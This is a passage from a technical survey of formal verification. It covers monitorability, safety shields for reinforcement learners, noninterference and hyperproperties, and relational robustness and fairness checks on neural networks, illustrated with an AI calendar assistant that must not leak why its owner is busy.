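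R1 passes the test because every violation occurs when a mail goes out, and the mechanism can block outgoing mail. It doesn't need to control the owner's approvals. If the mechanism only read the mail server's log after each delivery, sending would be an only-observable action, and R1 would be unenforceable even though it would still be a safety property. To tell whether a rule is enforceable, a developer therefore needs to know its class and which actions pass through the mechanism before they take effect.

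### Requirements that never get a verdict

A monitor that only reports violations does not need to control anything. Some requirements, however, give it nothing to report. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks addressed this in 2006 with a definition of monitorability, which Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart combined with three verdicts. After a finite prefix u, the verdict on a property P is:

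- true, if uβ ∈ P for every infinite continuation β;
- false, if uβ ∉ P for every infinite continuation β;
- unknown, otherwise.

A property is monitorable if every finite prefix has some finite continuation after which the verdict is true or false. The monitor therefore never reaches a point from which a definite verdict is impossible.

Every safety property is monitorable, because after any prefix u a monitor can still reach a verdict. If u is a bad prefix or can be extended to one, the monitor can reach the verdict false. Otherwise, no continuation of u violates the property, since every violation has a bad prefix, and the verdict is already true.

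Some properties outside the safety class are also monitorable. "The assistant sends the weekly summary at some time" (◇p) is a liveness property, and the monitor returns true as soon as the assistant sends the summary. For "infinitely often p" (□◇p), such as "the assistant keeps checking for new mail forever", the monitor never returns a definite verdict, because after any finite log the assistant could either keep checking forever or never check again. The table applies the definition to these and other requirements.

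| Requirement | Definite verdicts the monitor can reach | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no outside mail without prior approval | false | yes |
| An answer to every request within two working days | false | yes |
| ◇p: the summary goes out at some time | true | yes |
| p U q: the slot stays free until the invitee replies, and the reply comes | true and false | yes |
| □p ∧ ◇q: no calendar entry is ever lost, and the summary goes out at some time | false | yes |
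| □◇p: the assistant checks for new mail again and again | none | no |
| R2: every request eventually gets an answer | none | no |

A monitorable requirement can be violated without the monitor ever detecting it. An example is □p ∧ ◇q, where p means that no calendar entry has disappeared and q means that the summary has been sent. The requirement is monitorable because an entry could still disappear after any finite prefix, and the monitor would then return false. But if every entry survives and the summary is never sent, the verdict stays unknown forever. An operator who wants to be sure of catching every violation in a finite log needs a safety property.

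A program can construct a monitor from a formula in linear temporal logic. After each prefix, the monitor checks whether some continuation satisfies the formula and whether some continuation violates it. The verdict is unknown if both kinds exist, true if only satisfying continuations exist, and false if only violating ones do. R3 instead needs a monitor that compares several traces.

### Shielding a learning agent

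Halting is a poor response for a machine that is already moving. A mechanism that stops a car only at the last step before a cliff edge acts too late. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed a mechanism that acts earlier, called a shield. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly chooses an action, observes what happens and receives a reward, gradually learning which actions earn the most reward. Because it learns by trial and error, it may try dangerous actions. A shield is built before learning starts and keeps the learner from violating a given safety property.

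One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and after every change the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy, but nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Building the shield takes four steps.

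1. The developer writes an abstract model of the surroundings. It may be coarse, but it must allow everything that can really happen. For the tank, the limits on inflow and outflow are enough, and the model can leave out energy consumption.
2. A program combines the model with an automaton for the safety property into a game. In each round, one player, the environment, chooses what the learner observes next, and the other player, the system, chooses an action. The system loses if it ever violates the safety property. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
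3. The program computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. A standard method starts with all states in which no violation has occurred. It removes every state in which the environment has a move after which all of the system's actions lead out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes.
4. In each state, the shield permits exactly the actions that lead to a state in the winning region.

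The resulting shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. If the learner opened it at 94, up to 6 litres could flow in during the next three seconds with no outflow, and the tank could reach its limit of 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. If the valve closed at 3, the tank could be empty three seconds later.

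Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield to a learner. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. It also works with a program that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. In both cases, the learner's internal workings can be complicated, because the shield uses only observations and actions.

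A shield provably blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation that the learner could no longer be sure of avoiding. A coarser model allows more environments, so it makes the shield more restrictive. If the real environment does something the model excludes, such as producing an inflow of 3 litres per second, the shield no longer guarantees safety.

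A shield can also enforce a deadline, because it can choose an action in time, whereas a halting mechanism can only stop the system. Suppose the assistant works in steps of two minutes, and in each step it either answers the request at the front of its queue or does other work. Every request needs an answer within an hour, or thirty steps, and new requests arrive between steps. If any number of requests can arrive, no shield can guarantee the deadline, because thirty-one might arrive at once.

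Suppose the queue holds at most thirty requests and the mail server turns away the rest. The system can meet every deadline as long as each request at position j has at least j steps left. Answering the front request preserves this condition, because every other request loses one step and moves up one position. A new request has thirty steps left and a position of at most thirty, so it satisfies the condition too. The shield can therefore allow other work as long as each request at position j has more than j steps left. Otherwise it makes the assistant answer the front request. This works only if the assistant can write an answer in two minutes.

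### The 2017 experiments and later shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small simulated tasks. In one, a car learned to drive clockwise around a block in a field of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. That distance left enough room to turn away, since a quarter turn takes 12 steps and covers 36 pixels. Constructing the shield took two seconds. The car never crashed with the shield, but was still crashing at the end of the simulation without it. The shielded car also learned faster in the version without penalties for corrected actions.

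In another experiment, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a 9-by-9 grid without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. A shielded learner reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded learner given large penalties for unsafe actions did not. Both experiments support shielding only for simple worlds. For the grid, the researchers had a precise model of the environment, which developers seldom have outside a simulation. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main drawback of shielding. They consider it unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the surroundings, because the shield could not otherwise determine which actions to allow.

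Much of the later research tries to rely on less knowledge. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) addresses environments whose inner workings are unknown, and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) is about shields that can adapt. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on shields for learners that see only part of their surroundings and for several learners acting at once.

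Other researchers have changed the guarantee itself. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), for example, uses a probabilistic guarantee for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of a learner's environment. The original game treats every event the model allows as a possible next move by the environment, however unlikely. If every available action carries even a tiny risk of an accident, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. A probabilistic guarantee, like R4, can accept such a risk as long as it stays below a chosen limit.

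## Noninterference and other properties of sets of runs, 1982 to 2016

R3 requires that the slots the assistant offers not depend on why a slot is busy, which limits what a client can learn from a system that holds the owner's information. By 1982, computer security had many "security models" for such systems, but nobody had explained what a security model was. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed separating the policy, which states what a system must achieve, from the model, which describes what the system does. They stated policies using one concept, noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

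Their definition uses a deterministic machine that several people share. Each command changes the machine's state, and each user sees some output that depends on the state. Let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let view(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. For a set A of commands, let w∖A be the same sequence with every command in A deleted. The commands in A do not interfere with u if

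view(u, w) = view(u, w∖A) for every sequence w.

For R3, A contains the commands the owner uses to enter the reason for an appointment. Suppose the owner blocks Tuesday morning and labels the block "medical", and a client then asks for a slot. The client must see the same offer as if the labeling command were deleted from the sequence. Deleting a "staff meeting" label would leave the same shorter sequence, so the offer must be the same for both labels.

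This also rules out indirect disclosure. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, a file does not exist at the start, and the commands that create, change or delete it do not interfere with user u. The system must then always report to u that the file does not exist, whatever other people have done with it. However, the definition covers only what the model includes as output. Suppose the assistant takes longer to answer when the reason is medical, and the model includes the text of the offers but not their timing. R3 can then hold in the model even though a client who times the answers learns the reason.

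### Two acceptable runs that make an unacceptable system

A short proof shows that R3 is not a trace property. Suppose the owner is busy on Tuesday morning, for one of two reasons, and a client asks for a slot. The assistant can offer Monday or Wednesday, so there are four possible runs, one for each combination of reason and offer.

| Run | Reason | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| a | medical appointment | Monday |
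| b | staff meeting | Monday |
| c | medical appointment | Wednesday |
| d | staff meeting | Wednesday |

If R3 were a trace property, there would be a set P of acceptable runs, and an assistant would satisfy R3 exactly when all its runs were in P. An assistant that always offers Monday has runs a and b. It satisfies R3, so a and b must be in P. An assistant that always offers Wednesday has runs c and d and also satisfies R3, so c and d must be in P. A third assistant offers Monday if the reason is medical and Wednesday if it is a staff meeting, so its runs are a and d. Both are in P, so this assistant would have to satisfy R3. But it violates R3, because any client can work out the reason from the offer. R3 is therefore not a trace property.

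### Hyperproperties

In *Hyperproperties* (2009), a revision of a 2008 conference paper, Clarkson and Schneider developed a theory for requirements of this kind. A trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. A system with trace set T satisfies the hyperproperty H if T is a member of H. For R3, H contains {a, b} and {c, d} but not {a, d}. Every trace property P corresponds to the hyperproperty that consists of all the subsets of P, so the theory also covers R1 and R2.

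To extend safety and liveness to hyperproperties, Clarkson and Schneider gave the observer one more power. Someone who watches a single run sees a growing prefix. Their observer can also restart the system at any time, and so collects a finite set M of finite logs. A system T extends M if every log in M is a prefix of some trace in T. The system may have other traces too, because the observer may not have seen everything it can do. The definitions then follow the ones from 1985:

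- H is a safety hyperproperty (hypersafety) if every system outside H extends some finite M that no system in H extends.
- H is a liveness hyperproperty (hyperliveness) if, for every finite M, some system in H extends M.
- H is k-safety if it is hypersafety and M never needs more than k logs.

R3 is a 2-safety property because two logs together can refute it. If both show the same request, busy hours and random choices but different offers, they violate R3, and extending the logs or adding more runs cannot undo the violation. R1 is an ordinary safety property, which makes it 1-safety, the case k = 1.

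Larger values of k arise when an owner tolerates a limited leak. Suppose the assistant is deterministic and all reasons are equally likely. By a standard measure, it reveals at most n bits about the reason if it never produces more than 2ⁿ different offers for the same public input. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) expresses this limit as a requirement on 2ⁿ + 1 runs. Refuting a one-bit limit takes three runs with the same public input and different offers, while refuting a ten-bit limit takes 1,025.

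Some safety hyperproperties are not k-safety for any k. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system splits a secret into shares and may output any one of them in a run, but it must never output all of them across its runs. Revealing a secret with a hundred shares may take a hundred runs, and the number of shares has no limit.

Their example of hyperliveness comes from service contracts. Suppose the assistant's mean response time over all its runs must be at most an hour. An observer who has seen ten answers that took six hours each cannot conclude that the assistant violates this requirement, because ninety twenty-minute answers in other runs would bring the mean down to 54 minutes. No finite set of logs can prove a violation, since enough quick answers elsewhere could always bring the mean below the limit. A limit on the mean within each run would be a trace property, and a limit on every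 response time would be a safety property. An average promised over all customers is therefore much harder for any one customer to check.

Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. The proof follows the one for trace properties, with finite sets of logs in place of prefixes. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a medical records system that must keep records confidential and must eventually notify patients when someone has accessed their records. If confidentiality means that two runs with the same public inputs look the same to outsiders, the confidentiality requirement is hypersafety and the notification requirement is liveness.

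### Writing R3 in HyperLTL

A formula of linear temporal logic describes one run at a time. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, proposed an extension called HyperLTL, whose formulas can describe several runs together. In the notation that Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced a year later, a formula begins with trace quantifiers. The quantifier ∀π means "for every trace π of the system", and ∃π means "for some trace π of the system". Each statement in the rest of the formula has a subscript that shows which trace it describes. R2, for instance, needs only one trace:

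∀π. □(request_π → ◇answer_π)

R3 needs two:

∀π. ∀π′. (offer_π = offer_π′) W (public_π ≠ public_π′)

Here "public" stands for the requests, the busy hours and the random numbers that the language model uses, which are all the inputs except the reasons. The operator W means "unless", as in the earlier examples. The formula requires any two runs to make the same offers at every step until their public inputs differ, or forever if they never differ. It doesn't need to mention the reasons, because if two runs have the same public inputs, only a difference in their reasons can make their offers differ.

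Two finite logs cannot refute a more obvious formula, which requires two runs to have the same offers throughout if their public inputs are the same throughout. The public inputs might differ later, and the pair would then satisfy the formula whatever its offers were. Clarkson and colleagues' similar requirement, observational determinism, avoids this problem because it compares the public inputs only in the first state.

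The temporal operators advance through both traces together, so two runs differ under the formula if one makes an offer at step 5 and the other makes the same offer at step 6. The formula therefore detects delays that show up in the log, but not delays within a step. Clarkson and colleagues illustrate this limit with a program that counts a secret number down to zero. The program satisfies observational determinism, but anyone who can time it learns roughly how large the number was.

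Strict noninterference also forbids some disclosures that people want. A password checker has to reveal whether a password is correct, and the owner of the assistant may be happy for clients to know about public holidays. Goguen and Meseguer had argued against handling such cases with "trusted processes", parts of a system that may break the general policy, because it seemed unnecessarily dangerous to let them do anything they liked. A declassification policy instead names the fact that the system may reveal. If holiday means that the reason is a public holiday, R3 becomes:

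∀π. ∀π′. (offer_π = offer_π′) W (public_π ≠ public_π′ ∨ holiday_π ≠ holiday_π′)

The assistant may now treat holidays differently from other reasons, but it must still make the same offers for a medical appointment as for a staff meeting.

### Two copies of a program

A method called self-composition lets developers prove 2-safety properties with the tools they already have for proving safety properties of single runs. Clarkson and Schneider trace the method to several earlier papers. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004) reduced noninterference to a property of a program that contains two copies of the original, and Terauchi and Aiken (2005) showed that self-composition works for any requirement that two finite traces can refute.

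A five-line program, for example, offers a slot after the owner's last appointment of the day. The variable `end` is the hour when that appointment finishes, which clients may know.

```
gap := 1
if reason = "medical"
    then gap := 2
offer := end + gap
send offer to the client
```

To compose the program with itself, the developer adds a second copy in which every variable has a new name, marked with a prime:

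```
gap' := 1
if reason' = "medical"
    then gap' := 2
offer' := end' + gap'
send offer' to the client
```

The two copies run one after the other as a single program of ten lines. R3 becomes a statement about single runs of this longer program: if end = end′ at the start, then offer = offer′ when both copies have finished, whatever values the reasons have. There are four cases to check.

| reason | reason′ | offer | offer′ | Same offer if end = end′ |
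|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical | medical | end + 2 | end′ + 2 | yes |
| medical | other | end + 2 | end′ + 1 | no |
| other | medical | end + 1 | end′ + 2 | no |
| other | other | end + 1 | end′ + 1 | yes |

The second row is a violation. If the appointment ends at 11, the first copy offers 13:00 and the second offers 12:00. One run of the ten-line program is now enough to show the violation, which took two runs of the original. If the developer changes the first line to gap := 2, all four cases give the same offer, and R3 holds.

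Another approach, which takes less computation, tracks which variables a protected value can reach. Volpano and Smith designed a type system for this purpose, and every program that passes its check satisfies noninterference. Such a system does not compute the variables' values, so it would reject even the corrected program, in which a test on the reason still controls an assignment to gap. Self-composition accepts that program because the assignment makes no difference.

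Clarkson and Schneider generalized self-composition to k copies. For every k-safety hyperproperty, they construct a safety property that k parallel copies of a system satisfy exactly when the system satisfies the hyperproperty. The construction combines k logs into one, in which each entry contains the entries at that position in all k logs. A set of k logs that refutes the hyperproperty then becomes a single bad prefix. This also allows the invariant method to be used for k-safety. For R3, the invariant can be that both copies have the same queue and the same busy hours, which is often easier to state than everything a single copy computes.

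The drawback of using copies is the number of states. Two copies of a system with n states have up to n² combined states, and k copies have up to nᵏ. A calendar with twenty slots, each free or busy, has about a million states, so two copies have about a trillion. Requiring the public parts of the copies to agree rules out many of these combinations, but a language model has far too many internal states to list even for one copy.

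### Why the order of quantifiers matters

Developers often prove that a specification meets a requirement while it still leaves some choices open, and then write an implementation that settles them. The implementation refines the specification if every run of the implementation is also a run of the specification. Refinement can therefore only remove runs. This preserves trace properties, because if every run in a set is acceptable, so is every run in any subset.

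The same argument works for every HyperLTL formula that has only "for all" quantifiers. If every pair of runs in the specification passes the test, so does every pair in the implementation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement preserves all hypersafety requirements. Any finite set of logs showing that the implementation violates such a requirement would also show that the specification violates it, since the specification includes every run of the implementation.

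Requirements that say "there exists" can fail. Suppose a specification lets the assistant offer either Monday or Wednesday and does not say how it should choose. All four runs in the earlier table are then possible. Without recorded random numbers, runs a and c have identical inputs but different offers, so the two-run formula for R3 rejects the specification. A developer might instead require that whatever offer a client receives, any of the reasons could have accompanied it:

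∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. □(reason_π″ = reason_π) ∧ □(public_π″ = public_π′ ∧ offer_π″ = offer_π′)

For any two runs, the system must have a third that combines the first run's reason with the second run's public inputs and offers. This is a form of generalized noninterference, which Daryl McCullough had introduced for systems that make unpredictable choices. The specification satisfies it because its four runs include every combination of reason and offer.

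A programmer then implements the specification by offering Monday when the reason is medical and Wednesday when it is a staff meeting. This leaves only runs a and d. The specification allows both, so the programmer has followed it correctly. But the formula requires a run with a medical appointment and a Wednesday offer, and no such run remains. The developer's proof was correct for the specification but does not apply to the program that clients will use. According to *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, step-by-step development is well established for safety properties, but security properties tend not to be preserved by it. Mean response time has the same weakness, because an implementation that drops the quickest runs raises the mean.

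Generalized noninterference is also hard to test and can permit large leaks. It is a hyperliveness property, so no finite collection of logs can refute it, because a missing run might turn up later. It requires only that certain runs be possible, however unlikely they are. Suppose the assistant offers Monday in 99 percent of medical cases and 1 percent of staff meetings, and Wednesday otherwise. All four runs are possible, so the formula holds. But if both reasons are equally common, a client who is offered Monday can be 99 percent sure that the owner has a medical appointment. Clarkson and Schneider also define a probabilistic version of noninterference, which this assistant would violate.

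Goguen and Meseguer's definition avoids the difficulty because their machine is deterministic. We could state the definition as requiring that, for every run, there exists another run without the protected commands in which the observer sees the same thing. But a deterministic machine has only one run for the shorter sequence of commands, so requiring this of some run with that sequence is the same as requiring it of every such run. Clarkson and Schneider therefore classify the definition as hypersafety when only deterministic machines are considered.

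This is a good argument for recording the language model's random numbers as inputs. With the random numbers fixed, R3 is a 2-safety requirement, and a proof of it survives refinement. The developer must also make sure that the reason does not influence the random numbers. If medical appointments always came with one random seed and staff meetings with another, no two runs with different reasons would have the same public inputs, and the formula for R3 would hold without protecting the reason.

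### What an algorithm can decide

Model checking remains possible for hyperproperties. Clarkson and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide whether any given finite-state system satisfies any given HyperLTL formula. The memory and time needed depend mainly on how often the formula's quantifiers alternate between "for all" and "there exists". With no alternation, as in R3, memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, and the running time is polynomial. With one alternation, as in generalized noninterference, memory can grow in proportion to the number of states. Each further alternation makes the bound exponentially larger.

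The difference arises because a checker can refute R3 by finding one bad pair of runs, but to establish generalized noninterference it must find a matching third run for every pair, and there may be infinitely many pairs. Koleini and colleagues noted that self-composition does not seem able to express policies that mix universal and existential quantifiers over infinite runs.

The first tools were far from practical. Clarkson and colleagues wrote a prototype of about 3,000 lines of code that checked three security policies, including observational determinism and generalized noninterference. It took about ten seconds or less on systems of up to ten states, but could not scale to a thousand states. They presented it to show that such checking was possible, and expected better algorithms to handle larger systems.

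A different question is whether any system could satisfy a given formula. Developers want to know this before they start building, since their requirements may contradict each other. An algorithm can answer the question for formulas with only "for all" quantifiers. If a system satisfies such a formula, so does a system with just one of its runs, because a formula that holds for all runs still holds when some are removed. All the trace variables then refer to the same run, so the question becomes one about ordinary temporal logic, which algorithms can decide.

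Adding "there exists" changes this, because a formula can then require infinitely many runs. Suppose the summary must go out exactly once in every run, some run must send it at the first step, and for every run there must be another that sends it one step later. Only a system with infinitely many runs can meet these requirements. Such formulas can describe very complicated infinite sets, and satisfiability is undecidable for HyperLTL as a whole. *HyperLTL Satisfiability is Σ¹₁-complete* (2021) gives the problem's exact difficulty. Σ¹₁-complete problems are much harder than deciding whether a program halts. If a program halts, running it will eventually confirm this, but no procedure can confirm satisfiability for every satisfiable HyperLTL formula or contradiction for every contradictory one.

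### Comparing runs during operation

A monitor for R1 has to record which mails have approval and can discard that record when the run ends, but a monitor for R3 has to keep information from earlier runs. Shreya Agrawal and Borzoo Bonakdarpour addressed monitoring for k-safety requirements in *Runtime verification of k-safety hyperproperties in HyperLTL* (2016).

How much a monitor must store depends on the comparison. For R3, it can keep a table of each sequence of public inputs seen so far and the offers that followed. When a new run has the same public inputs as an entry, the monitor compares the offers and reports a violation if they differ. One entry for each input sequence is enough, because if two runs match the entry, they also match each other. The table doesn't contain the reasons, so the monitor need not handle protected information.

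This shortcut fails for requirements based on similarity, such as a rule that similar requests must receive offers at most a day apart. Robustness requirements for neural networks have this form. Two offers can each be within a day of a third and still be two days apart, so the monitor may have to compare each new run with all earlier ones. A thousand runs contain 499,500 pairs, and checking a 3-safety requirement on them could involve more than 166 million triples.

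The only useful verdict the monitor can return for R3 is that the assistant has violated it. It may seldom return even that, because normal use rarely produces two runs with the same public inputs, so staging a second run remains the better test.

The same table cannot turn the monitor into a reliable guard. Suppose that whenever an offer disagrees with the table, a guard replaces it with the stored one. All recorded runs would then be consistent, but the first offer for a given sequence of public inputs might still depend on the reason the owner was busy, and the client who received it would have learned something about that reason. R3 also covers the run that would have happened if the owner had been busy for another reason, and the guard has no record of that run.

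### Running the program once for each observer

Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens found a way to enforce noninterference in 2010 that creates the missing run. In secure multi-execution, the mechanism runs a program several times in parallel, once for each level of access. For the assistant, two copies are enough:

1. The public copy receives all the public inputs, and the word "busy" in place of every reason. The mechanism sends its offers to clients and discards anything it addresses to the owner.
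2. The private copy receives the public inputs and the real reasons. The mechanism sends its messages to the owner and discards its offers to clients.

The public copy protects the reasons in the same way as replacing them with "busy" did, but nobody has to find the part of the program that proposes slots or prove anything about the program. This makes the method attractive for programs too complicated to analyse. The owner can still ask what Tuesday's appointment is for, because the private copy has the answer.

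Unlike the guard with a table, this mechanism also preserves the behaviour of programs that already satisfy R3. Replacing the reasons with "busy" does not change such a program's offers, so clients receive the same offers as before, as long as both executions use the same random numbers. If a program violates R3, the mechanism changes its behaviour. In the original five-line program, the public copy never receives the word "medical", so it always sets the gap to one hour. Clients learn nothing about the reasons, but the owner loses the second hour of rest after a medical appointment.

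For the guarantee to cover timing, the public copy must be able to run without waiting for the private one. Otherwise, a slow computation on a medical appointment could delay an offer and reveal the reason. The order of messages to different people may change, which matters if an email to the owner was supposed to precede the offer to the client.

Secure multi-execution, like the rewriting, depends on correct labels, and an unmarked old mail about the appointment would defeat both. A declassification policy also needs an extra channel, because the public copy has no way to distinguish a public holiday from a hospital visit unless the mechanism supplies that one fact. In an assistant built on a language model, each request that reaches the model requires two calls instead of one.

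## Robustness, fairness and consistency under test as comparisons between runs, 2017 to 2026

R3 compares runs of the assistant that differ only in the reason for an appointment. Many requirements on neural networks have the same form. A bank that uses a network to decide on loans may want its decisions not to depend on an applicant's gender, or not to change when somebody rounds an income to the nearest hundred dollars. To find a violation, a tester has to run the network on two inputs and compare the outputs.

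One call of such a network is a short run in which the network takes a list of numbers x as input, computes an output f(x), and stops. If it makes no random choices, the input determines the rest of the run, so "for every trace" means "for every input". Liveness hardly matters here, since every call ends after a fixed number of steps.

### Classes of requirements on a network

In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) collected the requirements that researchers had stated for networks, often only implicitly, and asked which ones a single run can violate. The table shows the main ones for the loan network. Double bars denote the distance between two inputs, and ε is a small tolerance. For individual fairness, the input consists of a sensitive attribute s, such as gender, and the other attributes n.

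| Requirement | Formula, for all inputs | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output rule | P(x) → Q(x, f(x)) | trace property |
| Local robustness around a fixed input a with expected answer c | ‖x − a‖ ≤ ε → f(x) = c | trace property |
| Global robustness | ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → f(x) = f(x′) | 2-safety |
| Monotonicity | x ≤ x′ → f(x) ≤ f(x′) | 2-safety |
| Individual fairness | ‖n − n′‖ ≤ ε → f(s, n) = f(s′, n′) | 2-safety |
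| Group fairness (demographic parity) | the approval rate is the same for men and women | property of the output distribution |

Local robustness is a trace property because the formula contains the expected answer c, so each run near a is right or wrong on its own. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) instead requires the answer near a to match the network's answer at a. That version compares two runs, so, like R3, it is not a trace property. In practice, a checker can still treat it as one by running the network once at a and using the result as c.

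Monotonicity requires that an applicant with a higher income and otherwise identical data not do worse. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation imposes such constraints in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. Individual fairness requires the same decision for similar people. Seshia and colleagues classified fairness in general as a probabilistic hyperproperty. However, the formula in the table contains no probabilities, and *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) classifies this kind of fairness as 2-safety.

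Counterfactual fairness compares an applicant with the same applicant in an imagined world where a sensitive attribute, such as gender, is different. If a tester changes only that attribute in the input, counterfactual fairness is another 2-safety requirement. But a different gender might also have led to a different occupation or income. The version that Seshia and colleagues describe therefore uses a causal model to determine which two inputs to compare.

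Group fairness depends on how often each trace occurs, which a set of traces does not record, so the specifier has to add a distribution of applicants. The two kinds of fairness can also conflict. A network that uses only income gives men and women with equal incomes the same decision, but it approves women at a lower rate if the women who apply earn less. A network that approves men with high incomes and women with low ones may have equal approval rates, but it gives a man and a woman with the same income different decisions.

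Comparisons are attractive partly because they don't require a definition of the right answer. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks how anyone would specify "a car". Nobody has a formula for which pictures contain one, but it is easy to require that a network's answer stay the same when a picture shifts by a few pixels. A network that gives the same wrong answer for both pictures also meets this requirement. Seshia recommends starting with the whole system, for example with a rule that a moving vehicle always keeps a minimum distance from obstacles. This safety property doesn't refer to the network, but it helps engineers separate misclassifications that could cause a collision from harmless ones.

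### Why strict global robustness fails at a decision boundary

Taken literally, global robustness rules out almost every useful classifier. Suppose ε is $1,000, and the network refuses an applicant with an income of $20,000 but approves an otherwise identical one with $40,000. If we raise the income from $20,000 to $40,000 in steps of $500, the decision must change at some step. The applicants before and after that step are only $500 apart, so they violate the requirement. The argument works for any ε above zero if the inputs can vary continuously. As Athavale and colleagues point out, only a network that gives every input the same label would pass.

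One remedy is to compare scores instead of decisions. A score can rise gradually with income, so applicants with similar incomes can have scores that are close even if the bank approves only one of them. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a requirement of this kind, with one tolerance for the inputs and another for the outputs.

Athavale and colleagues keep the comparison of decisions but ignore cases in which the network is unsure. A classifier usually ends with a function called softmax, which turns its scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The largest of these numbers is the network's confidence, conf(x). For a threshold κ, they require for all x and x′:

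‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ → f(x) = f(x′).

Suppose a network approves incomes above $30,000. If x is the income in thousands of dollars, let the score for approval exceed the score for refusal by z = 2(x − 30). With two classes, the confidence is then 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)). Let ε be 1, or $1,000. At κ = 0.8 the requirement fails, because the network approves an income of $30,800 with a confidence of 0.83 and refuses one of $29,900. At κ = 0.9 the requirement holds, because the confidence exceeds 0.9 only if the income is at least $1,098 from the boundary, so no neighbour within $1,000 can be on the other side.

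Whether a network satisfies this definition depends heavily on how its scores are scaled. If a developer multiplies all the scores by ten, every decision stays the same, but the network now approves an income of $30,200 with a confidence of 0.98 and refuses one of $29,800, so the requirement fails at κ = 0.9. Dividing the scores by ten also leaves every decision unchanged, but makes the requirement easier to satisfy. A network whose confidence never exceeds κ satisfies it trivially. A proof of confidence-based robustness is therefore of little use unless the network is often confident and its confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy.

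### Running two copies of a network in one query

Self-composition, which turns a requirement on two runs into a requirement on one run of a doubled program, also works for networks. Athavale and colleagues duplicate every neuron and every connection, and give the copy its own input x′. They then pass the doubled network to Marabou, a solver for questions about neural networks, and ask it to find inputs for which three conditions hold together:

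- x and x′ are within the tolerance of each other;
- the first copy's confidence is above κ;
- the two copies give different answers.

Any such pair that Marabou finds is a counterexample. If Marabou proves that none exists, the requirement holds for every pair of inputs, including untested ones.

Each hidden neuron in these networks outputs the larger of its weighted input and zero, so a solver can treat it as a choice between two cases. A network with fifty such neurons has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases, and two copies of it have up to 2¹⁰⁰. Marabou avoids examining most of them by narrowing the range of values each neuron can take.

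Athavale and colleagues trained four networks of up to 50 neurons on public data about credit risk, income, repeat offending and law students' bar exams. One network was trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether defendants will offend again. On the German credit data, Marabou found counterexamples to global robustness for thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness for thresholds above 0.75. It proved the other three networks robust for thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less. The table shows the fairness results.

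| Data | Sensitive attribute | Threshold κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 seconds |
| German credit | age | 0.5 | proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 minutes |

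The credit network has two classes, so its confidence is never below 50 percent and the proofs cover practically every applicant. The last proof for COMPAS covers only defendants about whom the network is more than 99.9 percent confident. With a confidence threshold of 99 percent, Marabou still found two defendants of different ethnicity, with otherwise matching data, whom the network put in different classes.

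Some of the robustness proofs may have been easy because the networks rarely change their answer. About three quarters of the people in the income data earn $50,000 or less, so a network that predicted this for everyone would be almost as accurate as the one in the study, which was right 77 percent of the time. A network that always gives the same answer satisfies every 2-safety requirement in the earlier table, just as an assistant that does nothing satisfies R1.

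The method also becomes less precise as the number of classes grows. Marabou cannot handle softmax directly, so Athavale and colleagues approximate it with straight lines. By their formula, the error in the confidence is at most 0.01 for two classes, 0.34 for five and 0.51 for ten. To guarantee robustness above a confidence of 0.9 with ten classes, they would have to prove it for the approximate network at every confidence above 0.39.

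### Larger networks and checks on single answers

Seshia and colleagues expected 2-safety requirements on networks to be, in theory, not much harder to verify than ordinary safety properties. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* gives a more exact result for monotonicity, showing that checking it is computationally as hard as certifying robustness. The same solvers can therefore do both, although the two requirements mean different things. For networks with sigmoid activations instead of piecewise-linear ones, the paper shows that checking monotonicity is at least as hard as deciding a large class of statements about all real numbers, and gives this as the reason existing checkers avoid such networks.

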